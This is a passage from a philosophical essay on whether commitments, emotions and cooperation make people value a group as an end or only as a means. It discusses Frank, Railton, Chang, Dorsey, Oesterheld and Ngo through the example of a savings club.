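Refusing to be changed back has the same weakness. A well-made commitment includes declining any offer to undo it, as the traveller with the new rule declined the pill. A terminal value also doesn't always come with a wish to keep it. Someone hopelessly in love may want the other person to be happy for that person's own sake, yet be very glad to fall out of love.

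All four signs are better at exposing opportunists than at identifying people who value the group as an end. A commitment made to win the members' trust will produce any behaviour they would insist on before trusting her. Better evidence comes from things no member would think to require, such as whether she is pleased, years after the club has closed, to hear that one of them is doing well. Michael says in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* that it is not well understood how people judge the strength of each other's commitments or their own.

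### Feelings that pay because nobody calculated them

The economist Robert Frank thinks people often win trust by having feelings they did not choose for that purpose. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models tastes that develop because they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. Blushing can give away a lie, he notes, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage where trust matters.

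Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) extends this to the emotions. In Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt keeps people from cheating when cheating would pay, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by it. Other people can therefore rely on them in cases where a calculating person would let others down. In the publisher's description of the book (W. W. Norton, 1991), Frank writes that always pursuing self-interest is self-defeating, like trying to be spontaneous.

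Frank's main example is marriage. *The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) explains how he compares it to renting a flat. A landlord would like to evict his tenant whenever somebody offers more, and the tenant would like to move whenever something cheaper turns up. Neither could count on the other, so they sign a lease. Couples have the same problem, and Frank thinks love serves the same purpose as the lease. If a woman married her husband only because he was the best offer available, she would leave him when a film star moved in next door. If she married for love, Frank writes, "there would be at least a reasonable chance she would remain".

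Fessler and Quintelier object to calling emotions commitment devices, because this splits a person into a strategist and someone whose feelings the strategist uses. A wife does not usually decide to love her husband in order to keep him. Even if love evolved because it was useful, its usefulness explains why she has the feeling and is not what she wants. Her concern for him can therefore be a terminal value.

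Such feelings persist after they stop being useful. A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books gives the harmless example of a shopper who refuses to buy South African fruit under apartheid, even after hearing a convincing argument that the boycott won't help. Frank's opening example is a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, which Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes as irrational and self-defeating.

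Gelbart and colleagues tested Frank's account of love. If love exists to help people resist attractive alternatives, it should persist when the alternatives improve. Some earlier experiments supported this. People prompted to feel romantic love, for example, were better at suppressing thoughts of an attractive stranger. But in their first two studies, Gelbart and colleagues found that people felt more love the better their partner compared with the alternatives, and that love did not protect their satisfaction with the relationship when the alternatives were desirable. A third study followed people over time and found that love changed as the comparison changed. A fourth found the same link between love and a partner's relative quality in 44 countries.

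Gelbart and colleagues suggest that love keeps couples together mainly by discouraging other people from pursuing them. In their fifth study, the more clearly an action showed love for a partner, the more it put off potential rivals. Their example is an athlete who proposed in public at the Paris Olympics with a ring from a company that sells each customer only one in a lifetime.

These results count against the idea that love makes people indifferent to better offers, but they do not show that people love their partners as a means. Someone can want her partner to be happy for his own sake even if that concern would weaken when she met somebody more attractive, because what strengthens or weakens a value need not be its purpose. Frank claimed only that there was a reasonable chance she would stay. But a group that relies on its members' affection should probably not expect that affection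 to survive every competing offer.

### Loving for love's sake, on a condition

Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a man, Juan, whose love for his wife is sincere but conditional. Juan and his wife, Linda, live in different cities. When she is feeling low, he could make an extra trip to see her or give the fare to a charity that would do more good with it. He makes the trip because he loves her, without working out whether loving husbands are good for the world. But if he came to believe that living this way did harm overall, he would try to live differently.

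Juan's love resembles an instrumental value in that he would try to change if it did harm. But he does not love Linda because loving her improves the world.

The difference would show if Juan's beliefs changed. The woman in the penicillin example loses nothing she cared about when she stops wanting to give the drug. But if Juan became convinced that his marriage was doing harm, he would still love Linda. He would have to change how he lived and wait for his feelings to follow, giving up something he wanted for itself. The savings club could apply this test by proving to the woman who belongs to it that it would never benefit her again. If she leaves readily and without regret, she valued it as a means. If she leaves with regret, she probably valued it as an end, on the condition that it did not cost too much. If she leaves slowly but without regret, the delay might only be habit.

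Juan differs from MacIntosh's defender, who has instrumental reasons for his new terminal value but no longer has the old value when the two conflict. Juan keeps his concern for the general good, which can overrule his love at any time. This makes him safer to have around but perhaps a less reliable ally, because he might not stand by Linda when she needed him if doing so would terribly harm strangers.

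How far Linda can rely on Juan depends partly on how often he reconsiders their marriage. If he reviewed it every weekend, he would be back to calculating, and if he never reviewed it, the condition would make little difference. Railton's theory gives the coherent answer that he should reconsider as often as does the most good.

### Whether a commitment creates its own reasons

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that a commitment can give a person new reasons without working through affection. Dorsey (2016), in *The Normative Significance of Self*, quotes her example of someone who commits herself to a man called Harry and thereby *wills* his interests to be reasons for her to act. This kind of commitment is internal, so she doesn't have to promise anything and nobody else has to know. On this view, the woman in the savings club could make the other members' interests count for her by committing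 herself to them.

Dorsey tries to isolate this effect with a version of Sartre's story about the young man and his mother. Jean-Paul, the young man, privately commits to staying at home. He has promised his mother nothing, and she is a cynic who expects him to leave. He may not even prefer to stay. Dorsey still finds it plausible that he has more reason to stay than he had before. If that is right, his commitment has changed what he ought to do without changing what he wants or what anyone expects of him. MacIntosh's theory does not allow this.

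Dorsey, however, proposes that commitments strengthen reasons that already exist rather than create new ones. Suppose someone picks Harry's name at random out of the phone book and does him a good turn. They might have spent the time better, but it would be absurd to say that nothing counted in favour of helping him. Harry's interests must therefore already have been a reason for everyone.

The two accounts often imply the same action. Suppose a favour would burden the person doing it by 3 and benefit Harry by 10. If she gave his interests a weight of 0.1 before the commitment and gives them 0.5 after it, the benefit counts for 1 before and 5 after, so she should do the favour only once she is committed. Chang could describe the extra 4 as a new reason, and Dorsey could describe it as a stronger old one. The accounts differ when there is no existing reason to strengthen. Suppose the club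 has always met on Tuesdays, but Wednesdays would suit everybody just as well. Chang's account, unlike Dorsey's, seems to let a devoted member give herself a reason to defend meeting on Tuesdays.

The stranded traveller is a problem for Chang's account. If the traveller can make the driver's claim a reason by an act of will in the desert, it seems he can undo this by another act of will in the city, and a perceptive driver will know this. If Chang answers that undoing a commitment takes more than a change of mind, then something must be holding the commitment in place, such as the traveller's character, his affection or a rule he follows, and the driver would be relying on that.

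### Acting on everybody's utility function

An agent can give strangers' goals as much weight as its own without liking the strangers or promising them anything. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose between cooperating, which gives every other player $2, and defecting, which gives the defector $5. They each get $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. The organiser has picked them because they think alike, so a player who cooperates can expect the others to cooperate too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

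Oesterheld applies this idea to a universe, or a set of universes, so large that many distant beings reason as we do. These beings cannot affect each other, but some care about what happens far away. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is little left to reduce. She could reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or build a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with other values. If she builds the society, she has evidence that agents in the opposite position are reducing suffering where they live.

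Oesterheld concludes that all these agents should act on a single compromise utility function,

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* is one agent's utility function and each λ is its weight. The form comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high, and that requirement is enough to make the compromise a weighted sum. Oesterheld also argues that agents should not favour their own values. Suppose two agents in similar positions can each take *x* for themselves or give the other slightly more than *x*. If each has even a small bias towards its own values, there will be some cases in which both take the *x* and both end up with less.

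An agent that acts on *u*\* looks as if it values the whole group as an end. The weights suggest otherwise, because Oesterheld wants them to give every participant the same gains from the compromise. One of his examples has three players with different tastes in cake. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes them equally. If a cake of the less-liked flavour scores 1, and the third player scores 1 for either, the possible results are:

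| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes at the start | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| Score at the start | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Score after a trade that helps everyone | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Score if they maximise the plain total | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The unweighted total of the players' scores is highest when the second player gets both strawberry cakes and the first gets all four vanilla ones. The third player would then lose the only cake she had. Someone who valued a larger total for its own sake would accept this, but someone who joined for the gains would not. The scores also depend on arbitrary units. Tripling all of the third player's scores would represent the same tastes, but the total would then be highest if she got the vanilla cakes. Oesterheld therefore looks for a way to choose the weights that is fair to everyone taking part.

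The clearest test would be to tell these agents that their choices were not correlated after all. According to Oesterheld, the decision to cooperate depends on how many agents' choices are correlated with one's own, not on how many will defect. In the game for twenty people, suppose that a player's cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by δ. Cooperating then costs her $5 and brings her an expected 19 × 2 × δ = 38δ dollars, so it pays only if δ is above about 0.13. If δ is zero, she should defect, keep her $5 and go back to acting on her own utility function. A player who had come to care about the others as much as about herself would still cooperate, because giving up $5 would give them $38 in total.

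An updateless agent might be an exception. As in the copying example, it could choose its policy as though it did not yet know which of the twenty it would be. It would then cooperate with or without correlation, so this test could not distinguish it from an agent that cared about the others.

Oesterheld also considers both giving an AI system values inspired by this kind of cooperation and getting it to reason its way to cooperating. If designers made *u*\* the system's own utility function, it would have no reason to stop maximizing it on learning that the correlation was missing, whereas a system that had only reasoned its way to *u*\* would stop.

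### Care, cooperation and deference

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways of being altruistic towards someone. *Care* is concern for that person's welfare, as the altruist understands it. *Cooperation* is concern for their ability to achieve their own goals, and includes honesty and fairness. *Deference* is concern with obeying them, and includes loyalty and respect for authority.

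Ngo thinks care, cooperation and deference each suit a different balance of abilities. Care makes most sense towards those who are much less capable or cannot decide for themselves, such as infants and animals. Cooperation suits equals, and deference suits leaders or organisations that are more capable than oneself and can be trusted. Using the wrong one causes trouble. People who only care may end up fighting those they mean to help, who have their own idea of what is good for them. Cult leaders can easily exploit people who defer too readily.

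A member of the savings club could be loyal in any of these ways. If she cares about the others, she might secretly hold back part of the pool from a member who would gamble it away. If she is cooperative, she will hand it all over, because it is his turn. If she is deferential, she will do whatever the treasurer says. So neither breaking nor keeping the club's rules proves whether she values its members as ends or only as a means.

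Ngo asks whether principles of cooperation belong in a person's utility function or among her strategies. One reason to put them in the utility function is that people seem to care about honesty for its own sake, and most would still want love in the world if it stopped being useful. But such principles are hard to express as outcomes to increase, since nobody wants to fill the universe with as much honesty as possible. Someone who values cooperation both for itself and for its results may also be counting it twice.

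Suppose the woman loses 8 by helping to mend a fellow member's roof. Her concern for him makes helping worth 4, and the favours she can expect in return are worth 3. These total 7, so by that reckoning she should stay at home. If she also values cooperation itself at 2, the total is 9 and she helps, which leaves her 1 worse off by her other values. But if the other members can see that she gives cooperation this extra weight, they may trust her with an early turn, which could easily be worth more than an occasional loss of 1.

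Ngo settles on a compromise in which he values as ends the welfare of everyone who exists or might exist and the agency of those who exist now, with some bias towards himself and people close to him. He treats cooperation and deference as means to these ends, though he thinks they lead to strong principles. He would like updateless reasoning to justify care too, as a commitment one would have made before knowing one's place in the world. But he is unsure how updateless an agent should be, and he does not know what it would mean to make commitments "before" having any values.

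### Whether useful strategies harden into goals

Ngo has also argued that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He compares it with dividing genes into "terminal" ones, which organisms exist to pass on, and "instrumental" ones, which help pass on the terminal ones. If we called the genes for chlorophyll terminal, we would correctly predict that a plant's other genes would evolve to help pass them on. But no genes are terminal in this sense. The genes for chlorophyll came early, so many later genes depend on them, and replacing them would break too much.

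He thinks human values develop similarly. Children start with a few vague values and find strategies that serve them. These strategies gradually become goals, which need strategies of their own, and so on. We could then describe a person by saying which of her goals have power over others and which would be easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. In a process like bargaining, her goals can also give rise to compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each. On this account, if someone joined a club for the money and stayed for thirty years, there need not have been a particular day when the club changed from a means to an end.

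Fessler and Quintelier describe one way this hardening can happen. A man who cuts down on salt for his health gradually loses his taste for it, and a teenager who smokes to look fashionable becomes dependent on nicotine. Each acquires a new motive that can persist without the original one.

Several readers defended the old distinction between instrumental and terminal goals. One pointed out that instrumental goals, unlike terminal goals, depend on beliefs, as in the penicillin example. An instrumental goal can therefore be mistaken if the belief behind it is false. Another thought that Ngo's picture made false predictions, because many people work for years at jobs they never come to love, and many fall in love with an activity the first time they try it.

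The point about beliefs seems right, but it is compatible with much of Ngo's account. Suppose the woman values her club at 100 and then learns that it will never benefit her again. If its value to her falls to 0, she valued it purely as a means, and if it stays at 100, purely as an end. If it falls to 40, she valued it partly as both, so the distinction is a matter of degree, and the value she places on the club as an end may have been growing for years. Commitments make this harder to measure because a committed member will also stay after her beliefs about the benefits change. We would have to ask what she would want if the others released her from her commitment.

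In a further reply, a reader compared a mind to a company. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others. The company usually dismisses anyone who stops being useful, but some employees are hard to dismiss, and in time the staff push the founders to do what the staff want. The reader agreed that goals may behave like this but argued that this does not make it desirable. If the founders could press a button that kept the company working for its original aims, with no downside, they should press it. By the same argument, a more rational agent would prevent its strategies from turning into goals, and the traditional picture would describe it better than it describes us.

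A related worry is that each new goal is bad for the existing ones. Ngo replied that a new goal is no worse for existing goals than new staff are for existing employees. He assumes that an agent cannot create a goal without making it terminal to some extent, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. His critic responded that in many small cases we can work out what to do directly from the goal we already have, and asked why larger plans should be different.

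A later response proposed replacing "terminal" and "instrumental" with "unmanaged" and "managed". If part of a mind wants caffeine, it might set another part to work on getting coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and tea will do, the second part should give up rather than insist on going to the café. The first part therefore has to manage the second, by restricting what it can consider or being able to shut it down. But close management makes the second part less capable. The alternative is to rely on a part that already values honesty and cooperation and can safely be left alone. The savings club faces much the same choice between threatening its members and finding people who care about each other.

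The argument about the button assumes that pressing it has no downside. That may be roughly true for an agent whose goals nobody else can see. But suppose the woman had a button that would keep her loyalty a mere means, so that it disappeared as soon as it stopped serving her. If the other members could tell she had pressed it, they would not let her take the first pool.
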